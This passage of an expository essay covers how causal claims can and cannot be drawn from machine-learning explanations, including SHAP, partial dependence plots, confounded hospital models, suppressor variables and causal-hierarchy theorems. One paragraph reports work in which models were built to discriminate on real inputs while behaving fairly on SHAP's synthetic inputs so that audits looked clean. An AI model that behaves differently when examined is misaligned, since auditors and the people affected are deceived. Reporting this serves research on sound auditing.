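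*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) criticises a related measure of importance, in which an analyst shuffles one column of a dataset among the cases and records how much the model's error grows. If a dataset includes sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column creates pregnant men, and the measure then depends as much on the model's predictions for them as on its predictions for pregnant women.

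To find out how much this matters, they simulated data in which the right answer is known. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Five inputs had a weight of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of about 0.9. The other inputs were independent. A sound measure would rank the five equally, and the measure did so with linear regression. But with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and with small neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other three and often above an input with a weight of 1.2.

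A simpler simulation, with one relevant input and an irrelevant one correlated with it, shows how this happens. The random forest learned roughly the right function where there were data. There were no data where one input was high and the other low, and there its predictions also varied with the irrelevant input. Shuffling moves many cases into those regions.

A defender of marginal averages can reply that this finding is true of the forest, which does respond to the irrelevant input there. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, accepts that marginal averaging can require predictions for people under 16 with driving licences, but regards sparse data and poor extrapolation as practical problems that analysts can at least partly fix. The defender's reply is good for an engineer who expects strange inputs, but weaker for Jack, because the explanation of his diagnosis would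 then depend on how the model treats patients who could not exist. In Woodward's terms, an explanation of Jack's diagnosis needs to hold under interventions that produce plausible patients, and marginal scores mix those interventions with ones that produce implausible patients.

People can also exploit the weakness. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Dylan Slack and others, who built models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that a common version of SHAP generates. The resulting SHAP scores made the models look fair.

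Conditional averages avoid impossible inputs because they use only combinations that occur. But Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant copy of an input can change the conditional scores. In the two-input example, x1 would score 1/2 if it were the only input. It scores 1/4 with one copy and would score 1/6 with two, although the predictions are the same each time. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore disagree if only one counted a perfect stand-in for a sensitive characteristic as a separate input. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two averages a catch-22.

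Hooker and Mentch recommend other measures, such as training a new model without one of the inputs and comparing its errors with the original model's. This avoids extrapolation, but it tests whether the other inputs could make up for the missing one, which is a fact about the data. The model that diagnosed Jack might depend heavily on his heart rate even if a new model could do just as well without it.

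### Do conditional scores describe the world?

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) proposes a compromise in which neither average is right in general. Marginal scores suit people who want to be true to the model, and conditional scores suit people who want to be true to the data. Not everyone has accepted this, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as "a source of controversy". A stronger version of the proposal would recommend conditional scores to a doctor who trusts the model and hopes to learn from it why Jack is ill.

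The stronger version does not work, because conditional scores cannot distinguish causes from effects. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, consider a model that uses only the second of two correlated inputs, f(x1, x2) = βx2. Both inputs average 0, and the expected value of the second given the first is αx1. The conditional scores are

φ₁ = ½αβx1 and φ₂ = βx2 − ½αβx1

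With α = 0.8, β = 2 and both inputs at 1, the conditional scores are 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the model predicts bicycle rentals, x1 is the season and x2 is the temperature. The season affects the temperature, so it makes sense to give the season some credit. Suppose instead that the model predicts hotel bookings, x1 is the temperature and x2 is the season. Changing the temperature would not change the season, so it could not change the prediction, and the temperature deserves no credit. The input x1 would also deserve no credit if the two inputs only shared a cause. Yet the conditional scores are the same in all three cases, because the joint distribution of the inputs is the same.

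Heskes and colleagues therefore compute v(S) from the distribution of the other features under do(X_S = x_S), where the intervention is on the real features, not on the entries. This again gives 0.8 and 1.2 in the bicycle case, but it gives 0 and 2 in the hotel case. The method requires at least part of a causal graph of the features, which the correlations do not supply. Marginal scores are 0 and 2 in both cases. In the bicycle case, they leave out the season's indirect effect on predicted rentals, so they explain the predictions for 13-degree days in autumn and winter identically, even though 13 degrees is cool for autumn and mild for winter.

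Rozenfeld reaches a similar criticism by algebra. With two inputs, the conditional score of x1 is the average of the score it would get if x1 caused x2 and the score it would get if x2 caused x1, where both scores are computed by adding causes before their effects. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional averaging treats correlation as causation in both directions at once, and that nobody should use it when inputs are correlated.

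That goes too far if the question is about information. In the two-input example, learning x2 does change what one should expect the model to output, and the score of 1/4 reflects this. An auditor might want to know this, because a lender's model may ignore race and still treat applicants of different races differently by using their postcodes. The marginal score for race would be 0. Rozenfeld's argument does rule out reading a conditional score as the size of a causal effect.

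Even with a causal graph of the features, these scores would not explain why Jack is ill, because they all divide up a prediction. In König's classification, marginal SHAP scores describe how interventions on a model's inputs affect the prediction, and conditional ones describe how the features are associated with the prediction. If Jack's fast heart rate is a symptom, it could have a high score by any of these methods without being a cause of his illness.

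### Partial dependence and back-door adjustment

Marginal averaging can nevertheless recover the effect of a real intervention on a real outcome if certain assumptions hold. The result concerns the partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001. To see how a model's output depends on an input X, the analyst sets X to some value x in every case of a dataset, leaves the other entries alone and averages the predictions. Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve:

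PD(x) = Σ_c f(x, c) P(c)

Here c runs over the combinations of values that the other inputs, C, can take. This is the marginal average from before, with X as the only input in S.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, observed that Friedman's formula is the same as one that Pearl had published in 1993 for estimating causal effects without an experiment. The job-training model shows where Pearl's formula comes from. Because do(A = a) replaces only the equation for enrolment A, background L keeps its distribution P(l), and employment Y depends on L and A exactly as before. It follows that

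E[Y | do(A = a)] = Σ_l E[Y | A = a, L = l] P(l)

For people who happen to have enrolled, the weights would be P(l | a) instead of P(l), which is how the confounding enters. For a supervised model trained on A and L with squared loss, the ideal solution is f(a, l) = E[Y | A = a, L = l]. Substituting this into Pearl's formula gives PD(a).

In the drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues, suppose a model receives both the treatment and whether the patient is resistant, and learns the four survival rates correctly. Its partial dependence on the drug averages those rates over the whole population, which gives survival rates of 0.25 with treatment and 0.4 without it, as a randomised trial would. If the treatment were the model's only input, the plot would show the raw survival rates from the records, 0.74 and 0.32, and the drug would look beneficial.

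For Pearl's formula to apply, C must satisfy the back-door criterion, which has two parts. No variable in C may be a direct or indirect effect of X, and C must block every back-door path, which is any path between X and Y in the causal graph that begins with an arrow into X. In the job-training model, the only such path is A ← L → Y, and including L in C blocks it.

Including more variables in C is not always safer, because it can open a blocked path. On the path X ← U → W ← V → Y, two arrows meet at W, so the path is blocked as long as W stays out of C. Including W alone opens it. For example, a dead battery and an empty tank may be unrelated among cars in general, but if a car will not start and its battery is fine, the tank is more likely to be empty.

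Zhao and Hastie set three conditions for reading a plot causally. The model must predict well enough to approximate the true relationship. The analyst must know enough about the causal structure to justify the back-door criterion. The analyst also needs a suitable way to display the result, such as a partial dependence plot or an individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate curve for each case.

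They applied this to a well-known dataset of house prices in 506 areas of Boston, which two economists had used in 1978 to study what people would pay for clean air. They trained three kinds of model and plotted the predicted price against the concentration of nitrogen oxides. The economists had assumed a smooth relationship, but the curves suggest that price hardly responds to pollution until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per ten million, and then drops.

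Treating the drop as an effect of pollution requires assuming that pollution affects none of the other inputs and that those inputs block every back-door path. Zhao and Hastie find the first assumption quite reasonable, but it is open to doubt because the inputs include the share of lower-class residents, and dirty air could change who lives in an area. They leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from remaining confounding, and recommend using such plots to suggest hypotheses for a more carefully designed study.

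Requiring accuracy also brings back the problem of impossible inputs. Pearl's formula combines each value of X with every value of C, so the model has to be accurate even for combinations that are rare or absent in the data. If the most polluted areas are all near the city centre, the curve at high pollution depends partly on predictions for heavily polluted outer suburbs, which the model has learned little about.

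### Causal dependence plots

The Boston data also illustrate how holding other inputs fixed can remove part of X's effect when some of those inputs are themselves effects of X. Houses farther from the main employment centres cost more in the raw data but less in Zhao and Hastie's curves, which hold the other inputs fixed. The curves fall substantially only very close to the centres. Both patterns can reflect real effects. Areas far from the centre may have less crime, which raises prices, while buyers choosing between otherwise similar areas pay more for the closer one. Holding crime fixed removes the first effect and leaves only the direct effect of distance.

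*Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2024) lets the analyst choose which effect to plot. The analyst supplies a causal model of the inputs, which need not include the outcome. For each case and each value x, the method uses the causal model to work out what the other inputs would have been under do(X = x). It then feeds the altered case to the trained model and records the prediction. The curve shows the average prediction across all cases at each x.

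Their main example has parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S, in arbitrary units:

- F = 2P³ + noise
- S = F − P² + noise

Suppose a model has learned the salary equation exactly and predicts F − P². If we ignore noise, an income P of 0.5 gives funding F of 0.25 and a predicted salary of 0. Raising income to 1 while holding funding at 0.25 lowers the prediction to −0.75. If funding instead follows its own equation, it rises to 2 and the prediction rises to 1. The ordinary partial dependence plot would show the fall, and what Loftus and colleagues call a total dependence plot would show the rise.

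It can be proved that a partial dependence plot always shows the direct dependence of the prediction on X, with the other inputs held at their observed values. This result does not require the back-door criterion, because it concerns the model's prediction rather than the outcome. If X affects none of the other inputs, the curves for direct and total dependence are the same.

The choice can reverse a conclusion on real data too. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on measurements from human cells to predict the level of the protein p44/42 from the levels of other molecules, including the protein PKA. With the other inputs fixed, the predictions fall overall as PKA rises, and SHAP scores show the same trend. When the other molecules respond to PKA according to a published causal graph, the predictions rise. A biologist planning to raise PKA in living cells, where the other molecules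 would be free to respond, could easily form the wrong hypothesis from the standard plot.

The method can also show how predictions depend on a variable that the model never receives, provided the causal model connects that variable to the inputs. An auditor could use the method to study how race affects a lender's decisions through postcodes.

All of this depends on the causal model the analyst supplies, and a wrong one can produce misleading curves. If two graphs are plausible, the analyst can at least plot the range between the curves they imply. A correct graph also does not fix a predictor that has learned the wrong relationship. When Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on the simulated salary data, its predictions rose with parental income when funding was held fixed, although the true direct effect is negative. Even with an accurate causal model of Jack's body, such a plot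 could show how a drug that slows the heart would change his diagnosis, but not whether the drug would treat his disease.

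## Why models fitted to associations can mislead about causes

A model can accurately predict which patients will die and still predict poorly what would happen if a hospital treated them differently. The drug that looked beneficial because doctors gave it mostly to resistant patients was one example. Models can mislead in several other ways, some of which have occurred in real hospital data.

### Treatment that depends on risk

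In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one of the methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

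The rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked well enough to lower their death rate below that of other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner.

Some invented death rates show how this can happen. Suppose every asthmatic receives intensive care, but only a tenth of the other patients do.

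| | Without intensive care | With intensive care | In the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthmatics | 20% | 6% | 6% |
| Other patients | 12% | 4% | 11.2% |

A model trained on these records would correctly predict a death rate of 6 per cent for asthmatics and 11.2 per cent (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 4) for the others, as long as doctors didn't change how they treated patients. But if a hospital used those predictions to decide who could stay at home, it would choose the asthmatics first, and 20 per cent of them would die. No algorithm could learn the 20 per cent figure from these records, because they contain no asthmatic who went without intensive care.

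In a sense, asthma does lower the risk here, because it leads to intensive care, which prevents deaths. But the model's predictions are based on how the hospital assigns care now, and the hospital is considering changing that.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a weight. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor.) The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to correct it. But they worried that the networks might also have learned similar patterns that nobody had spotted, for instance among pregnant women. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but a doctor could correct that by changing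 the weight for asthma.

The worry seems to have been justified. Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11 per cent of whom died. They used a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus terms for a few pairs of inputs. It again treated asthma as protective. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, perhaps because those patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the old neural network had probably also learned the pattern for chest pain, but nobody noticed because the rule-based method had produced no rule about it.

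### Proxies and reversed arrows

The pneumonia model also predicted a lower risk for patients whose blood urea nitrogen nobody had measured. Doctors tend not to order this test for people who look healthy, so the missing result is a proxy, an input that helps prediction by standing in for something else. It does not cause the lower risk, so cancelling the test for everyone would not save lives.

Proxies can be harder to recognise when they are treatments. Caruana and colleagues trained another model on nearly 200,000 hospital patients to predict who would return within 30 days. It gave one patient a 93 per cent chance of returning, and the six inputs that most raised the predicted risk were all drugs. They included chemotherapy, steroids that suppress the immune system, and a medicine for the nausea that chemotherapy causes. To a doctor, the list suggests a cancer that is not responding to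 treatment. Stopping the nausea medicine would not affect the cancer. Caruana and colleagues state that the model is not causal and that human experts have to work out the reasons for such patterns.

Sometimes the outcome causes the input, as when an infection causes a fever and a model uses the fever to predict the infection. An example adapted from Bareinboim and colleagues shows that opposite causal directions can produce the same data. Suppose a cell contains three molecules, X, Z and Y, each either high or low. In one possible cell, X is high half the time, Z matches X nine times in ten, and Y matches Z nine times in ten. In another, the influence runs the other way. Y is high half the time, Z matches Y nine times in ten, and X matches Z nine times in ten.

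The two cells produce exactly the same data. When X is high, Y is high with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and a model that predicts Y from X will learn this number in either case. If a biologist forces X to be high, the probability that Y is high is again 0.82 in the first cell. In the reversed one it stays at 0.5, because X is at the end of the chain and affects nothing.

Knowing which event came first rules out some reversals, but not all. An illness can cause symptoms for years before anyone records a diagnosis.

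### Which inputs the model receives

The apparent effect of an input can change when someone adds other inputs to the model. Lipton mentions that the association between flu vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. In invented numbers, let half the population be vulnerable. Flu strikes 20 per cent of vulnerable people without the vaccine and 10 per cent with it, and 4 and 2 per cent of everyone else. Vaccination halves the risk in both groups. But 80 per cent of the vulnerable get vaccinated, and only 20 per cent of the others:

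- vaccinated: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 per cent catch flu
- unvaccinated: 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2 per cent catch flu

A model without an input for vulnerability would associate the vaccine with more flu. Adding that input reverses the sign of the association, and the new sign is correct here because vulnerability is a confounder.

It would be convenient if adding inputs always helped like this. It does not help when the extra input is a mediator, a variable through which the cause produces its effect. Suppose X is a runner's hours of training, Y is fitness and Z is performance in a race, in suitable units, with U and V as unrelated noise:

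Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V

An extra hour of training adds 1 to performance directly and 3 × 2 = 6 through fitness. A model that predicts performance from training alone therefore gives training a weight of 7. If the model also includes fitness, that weight drops to 1. The second model predicts better because fitness adds information, but a runner who wants to know what another hour would do needs the total effect of 7.

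Adding a common effect of two independent variables to a model can create an association between them. Suppose 10 per cent of people have an infection and, independently, 10 per cent have an allergy. Either one causes a runny nose, and nothing else does. Knowing whether someone has an infection does not help a model predict allergy, since the probability is 10 per cent either way. If the runny nose is added as an input, the predictions become much better, but infection looks like strong protection against allergy. This is because, among people with runny noses, everyone without an infection has an allergy, while only 10 per cent of those with an infection do. The same pattern would appear if a clinic kept records only of people with runny noses, even if the model did not have the runny nose as an input.

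Someone who picks inputs by how much they improve the predictions would accept both fitness and the runny nose.

### Suppressor variables

An input can even get a large weight when it has no association with the outcome by itself. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recording. One channel picks up the brain signal of interest, s, mixed with interference from the heartbeat, d. Another channel picks up only the heartbeat:

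x1 = s + d and x2 = d

The best predictor of s is x1 − x2. If s is 1 and d is 5, the channels are 6 and 5, and their difference is s. The heartbeat channel has a weight as large as the other channel's, although it does not contain s. Statisticians call an input like this a suppressor because it helps suppress noise in another input.

In a second example, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition that the researchers want to detect, and the other has a correlation of about zero. The best linear combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92, and it gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place.

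*cc-Shapley* (2026) treats suppression and the runny-nose problem as two forms of the same problem. The reading x1 is a common effect of s and d. If we know that x1 is 6, a strong heartbeat implies a weak signal, even though the two are unrelated in general.

The weight on x2 is a correct description of the model, since editing that entry does change the output. It is misleading only as a description of the brain. Many attribution methods have the same limitation. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores exactly for a problem with two inputs, where only the first is related to the outcome but both contain noise. If the noise in the inputs has standard deviations σ1 and σ2 and a correlation of c, the best linear rule has weights in the ratio

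w2 / w1 = −c σ1 / σ2

With equally noisy inputs and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is four fifths the size of the other input's. Its weight is zero only when the noise is uncorrelated. Most of the methods that Wilming and colleagues examined, including permutation importance and partial dependence plots, also give the suppressor a role whenever the noise is correlated. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found that many popular methods performed poorly on simulated data of this kind.

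Both of these works count an input as important only if it is associated with the outcome. That definition would not suit an engineer, since a failure of the heartbeat channel would ruin the predictions. For a scientist looking for causes, however, *Feature salience* (2026) argues that methods which credit suppressors will systematically produce false positives. It also discusses images with watermarks, where a high score for the watermark might mean that the model uses it as a shortcut to the answer or only to subtract noise. A model that only uses the watermark to subtract noise need not do any worse on images without one, and we cannot tell from the scores alone which use the model is making of it.

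Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction for linear models that replaces each weight with a score based on the covariance between that input and the model's output. The heartbeat channel then scores zero. Brain researchers still use the correction, for example in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* explains why it is needed, using head movement in the scanner as an example of noise. The correction removes inputs that have no association with the prediction, but it does not show which of the remaining inputs are causes. In a model of storms, for example, a barometer would keep its high score even though it does not cause storms.

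### Equally accurate models

Different models might fit the same data about equally well but suggest different conclusions. This is bound to happen when two inputs are always equal, as in the earlier example, because a model can use either of them and fit the data perfectly. Suppose the inputs are the amount of water a field received and the reading on its water meter. A model that predicts the harvest from the meter reading seems to imply that a farmer could improve the harvest by changing the meter reading.

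Real cases are harder to interpret. The five kinds of model that Caruana and colleagues compared on the pneumonia data had similar AUCs, from 0.843 to 0.858. In their preferred model, the risk of death jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. They speculate that the first jump may reflect changes in health insurance at retirement and that the second may arise because doctors treat people over 85 differently, but they also allow that the second may be an artefact. A version of the model built from smooth curves captures the general rise in risk with age but misses these jumps.

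*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary researcher, Laura, who trains a neural network to predict the mathematics grades of pupils in Portugal. She then plots how the average prediction varies with pupils' grades in Portuguese language. Other models with similar accuracy give her different curves. When she calculates the uncertainty, she finds she can trust the curve for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 (out of 20), but not outside that range, where there are few pupils.

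Data from more pupils would help Laura estimate the ends of her curve, but the curve would still not show what would happen if a school improved its Portuguese teaching. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that interpreting even the ideal predictor can reveal only associations unless the researcher adds further assumptions.

### Systems that no observation can tell apart

The training example has the same equations as the true system in Woodward's pair, discussed earlier in connection with invariance. The rival system has the same equation for Y but replaces the other one with Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such systems "observationally equivalent" because they imply the same correlations. Yet an intervention that raises Y by 1 raises Z by 3 in the true system and by 0 in the rival.

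A supervised model that predicts Z from X and Y would learn X + 3Y whichever system had produced the data. This is obvious for the true system. In the rival, Y is useful because it reveals U, which equals Y − 2X, and the best prediction is

7X + 3(Y − 2X) = X + 3Y

The weight of 3 on Y is therefore a causal effect in one system and due entirely to confounding by U in the other. Knowing that Y and Z have no hidden common cause would rule out the confounded system, but that knowledge would have to come from outside these data.

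### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this problem is general. In their terms, a higher rung of Pearl's ladder collapses to a lower one for a structural causal model if every other model that matches it on the lower rung also matches it on the higher. If the interventional rung collapsed to the associational one, correlations would determine every causal effect. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost all structural causal models, no rung collapses to a lower one.

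The proof for this pair of rungs constructs a rival causal model. In this model, a single hidden variable picks a complete row of data, with the same probabilities as in the real records, and each observed variable copies its own entry from that row. The model generates exactly the same distribution of data as the real system, but none of its observed variables affects any other.

In the earlier drug example, giving the drug to everyone instead of no one would cut survival from 40 to 25 per cent. The records also fit a rival model in which the drug does nothing and survival would be the recorded 44 per cent in either case.

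If the real variables have no association, the rival model must instead include an effect that doesn't show up as an association. Suppose half of a group takes a treatment, and the recovery rate is one half both with and without it. The treatment may be useless, or it may be that everyone who went without it and stayed ill would have recovered with it, and that it makes no difference to anybody else. In the second case, giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate from a half to three quarters.

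The drug records also illustrate how much data alone can settle. In that population, 21.5 per cent took the drug and survived, and they would still survive if everyone took it. Another 7.5 per cent took it and died, and they would still die. The remaining 71 per cent did not take it, and nothing in the records shows how they would have fared with it. The survival rate if everyone took the drug could therefore be anything from 21.5 to 92.5 per cent. Records of ten million more patients would make the estimates of those limits more precise but would not narrow the range between them.

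"Almost all" has a technical meaning in the theorem. Bareinboim and colleagues represent everything that a structural causal model implies on the three rungs as a point in a high-dimensional space. The points where a collapse occurs have a total volume of zero, just as a line on a page has no area. Such points exist, but a model picked at random from any smooth distribution would have zero probability of being one of them. The step from association to intervention has no exceptions. They all involve the counterfactual rung, which can collapse to the interventional one when, for instance, the relationship between the variables is deterministic.

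In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked whether a powerful enough neural network could avoid this problem. They studied neural causal models, which are much better suited to the task than ordinary supervised models. A neural causal model is a structural causal model in which a separate neural network computes each variable from its direct causes and some random numbers, so a researcher can intervene by replacing one of the networks. They proved that for any structural causal model whose variables take finitely many values, some neural causal model matches it on all three rungs.

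Xia and colleagues also proved that the hierarchy theorem still applies to neural causal models. A model that reproduces the observed data perfectly may predict the effect of an intervention incorrectly, because other models reproduce the data equally well but predict different effects. Making the networks larger doesn't help, because networks flexible enough to represent the true system can also represent the alternatives. To choose among them, Xia and colleagues add assumptions about which variables affect which and where there may be hidden common causes.

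## What a learned model needs before it can answer causal questions

To choose among causal models that fit the same data equally well, an analyst might assume part of the causal structure, compare data from several settings, or use records of what happened when people intervened. Each approach can make some causal questions answerable, but the conditions it requires may not hold.

### Assuming a causal diagram

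Xia and colleagues build an assumed causal diagram into the structure of a neural causal model. The diagram's arrows determine which variables each variable's network receives as input, and two networks share a random input if their variables may have a hidden common cause. Training then searches only among models consistent with the diagram.

Even with the diagram, the data may fit more than one answer, so the method checks whether the effect is identifiable, meaning that the data and the diagram together allow only one. It trains two versions of the model to reproduce the observed data, one making the effect as large as possible and the other as small as possible. If the two agree, their common answer is the estimate. Otherwise, the effect is not identifiable and the method gives no estimate. Xia and colleagues proved that, in principle, this check is always correct for a given diagram.

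In the drug example, the drug looked beneficial because doctors gave it mostly to resistant patients. If the records contain only treatment and survival, and the diagram allows a hidden common cause of both, the two versions would put survival if everyone took the drug at 21.5 and 92.5 per cent, the limits calculated earlier. If the records also include resistance, and the diagram has no other common cause, both versions give the correct 25 per cent.

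An effect can be identifiable even when nobody has recorded the confounder. Suppose a hidden trait influences both who takes a pill and who recovers. The pill works only by raising the level of a substance in the blood. Hospitals record this level, and the trait does not directly affect it. The pill's effect on the level is then unconfounded, and so is the level's effect on recovery among people who made the same choice about the pill. Front-door adjustment combines these two effects to find the pill's effect on recovery. If the pill raises the chance of a high level from 0.2 to 0.7, and a high level raises the chance of recovery by 0.4, the pill raises the chance of recovery by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

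All these answers depend on the diagram. In the three-molecule example, a model with the chain running from X to Y and a model with the chain reversed would both fit the data and pass the identifiability check, so an analyst who drew the arrows backwards would not learn of the mistake from either test.

Other learners assume identifiability and concentrate on estimation. Stefan Wager and Susan Athey developed one of these, the causal forest, from the random forest. The trees in a random forest divide people into groups with different outcomes, while those in a causal forest divide them into groups in which the treatment has different effects. Each effect is estimated by comparing treated with untreated people in the same group. In the flu example, a causal forest with enough data could show that the vaccine lowers the risk by more percentage points for vulnerable people than for everyone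 else.

A learned model could not estimate the effect of a flu vaccine if nobody had recorded who was vulnerable. Vulnerable people are more likely to be vaccinated and more likely to catch flu, so the vaccine would appear to cause flu. Each group must also contain both treated and untreated people, unlike the asthmatics, who all received intensive care.

### Comparing environments

Analysts who cannot draw the diagram may still have data from several environments, such as different hospitals or experimental conditions. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses the differences between environments to look for causes. The equation that determines an outcome from its direct causes should stay the same in all environments where nobody has intervened on the outcome itself. A prediction based on those causes should therefore work equally well across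 those environments, while a prediction based on other variables may not. This method turns Woodward's idea of invariance into a statistical test.

Suppose rainfall X raises the level of a river Y, which increases flood damage Z. In suitable units, measured from their averages,

Y = X + U and Z = Y + V

where U and V are unrelated noise with a variance of 1. Rainfall has a variance of 1 in one region and 4 in another. The analyst does not know the equations and tries to predict the river level from every possible set of the other variables:

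| Predictors | Best prediction and error variance, region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, error 2 | 0, error 5 |
| X | X, error 1 | X, error 1 |
| Z | 0.67Z, error 0.67 | 0.83Z, error 0.83 |
| X and Z | 0.5X + 0.5Z, error 0.5 | 0.5X + 0.5Z, error 0.5 |

Two sets, X alone and X with Z, give the same result in both regions. The method reports only the variables that belong to every set that passes, which here is just X, rainfall. It leaves out flood damage, although including it halves the error and an ordinary supervised model would use it. With real samples, the analyst chooses a confidence level, such as 95 per cent, and with at least that probability every reported variable is a direct cause.

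The environments have to differ in the right ways. If the two regions differed only in how noisy the damage figures were, the empty set would also pass the test. Because the empty set contains no variables, the method would report nothing, which is uninformative but not wrong. A dam in one region that changes how the river responds to rain would be a more serious problem, because the correct set would then fail the test and the guarantee would no longer hold. A hidden common cause of rainfall and river level could have the same result. The analyst doesn't need to know exactly what differs between the regions, but does need to assume that the river's own equation is the same in both.

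### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, suppose that a system already makes good decisions under many interventions and ask what it must have learned. The system, which they call an agent, observes some variables and makes a decision, and a known utility function scores the result. A supervised model fits this description if its prediction counts as the decision. The agent's regret is the highest possible expected utility minus the expected utility it achieves.

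The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

- The decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine the utility. A diagnosis, for instance, does not change the disease.
- No single way of deciding is best for every distribution of the environment's variables.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place and adapts without retraining.
- Its regret stays below a bound δ after every "local" intervention on the environment's variables, including variables it cannot observe, and after every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention fixes a variable or changes it by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as adding 2.

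If δ is zero, the agent's decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. This holds for almost all decision tasks, with "almost all" used in the same technical sense as in the causal hierarchy theorem. If δ is small, the decisions determine an approximate causal model. Its errors are at most roughly proportional to δ, and it may lack some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

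The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision switches. In the barometer example, storms occur with probability 0.8 when pressure is low and 0.2 when it is high. Suppose a forecaster with no instruments gets one point for a correct forecast, and someone else can control both the pressure and the storms. This person forces the pressure low, then leaves the weather alone with probability q and otherwise prevents any storm. The chance of a storm is 0.8q, so an ideal forecaster who knows q switches from "no storm" to "storm" when 0.8q passes 0.5, at q = 0.625. An onlooker who does not know the 0.8 probability can calculate it from the switching point as 0.5 / 0.625.

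A similar mixture with high pressure, in which the device sometimes causes a storm, gives the probability of 0.2. The two probabilities differ, so pressure affects storms. Forcing the barometer's needle down and then up would give the same probability of a storm both times, so the needle does not affect them. The full proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back through their causes.

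Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and a choice between two decisions. They recovered causal models from the decisions alone and measured how the models' accuracy depended on the regret they allowed.

This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because knowledge of the best decision after each intervention is already information from the interventional rung. Richens and Everitt show that this information is enough to answer every other question on that rung, but they do not explain how an agent could acquire it. Observations of the three molecules alone do not determine whether forcing X high affects Y, so no method of training only on them could guarantee good decisions after that intervention. The limits on discovering causes from data therefore also limit a model's ability to adapt to new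 conditions.

The assumption about regret is demanding, since few real systems face interventions on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would reveal only part of the causal model. The theorem also uses "learned" in a weak sense, meaning that someone could work out the causal model from the agent's decisions. A table listing the right decision for every intervention would satisfy the theorem, even if nothing in it resembled a causal graph.

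### Agents with many goals

The 2024 theorem leaves out agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as robots. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover this case, but they vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The agent can see the current state, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. Goals consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and the agent achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its choices then determine each transition probability P with an error of at most

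√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot might have to push a sticky door 100 times and choose whether to aim for at most k openings or for more than k. A capable robot will choose the option that is more likely to succeed, so the value of k at which its choice switches shows roughly how often the door opens. An agent with only immediate goals does not need to know transition probabilities like this one. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing such an agent that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are.

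An experiment also tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered probabilities was still low. This error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

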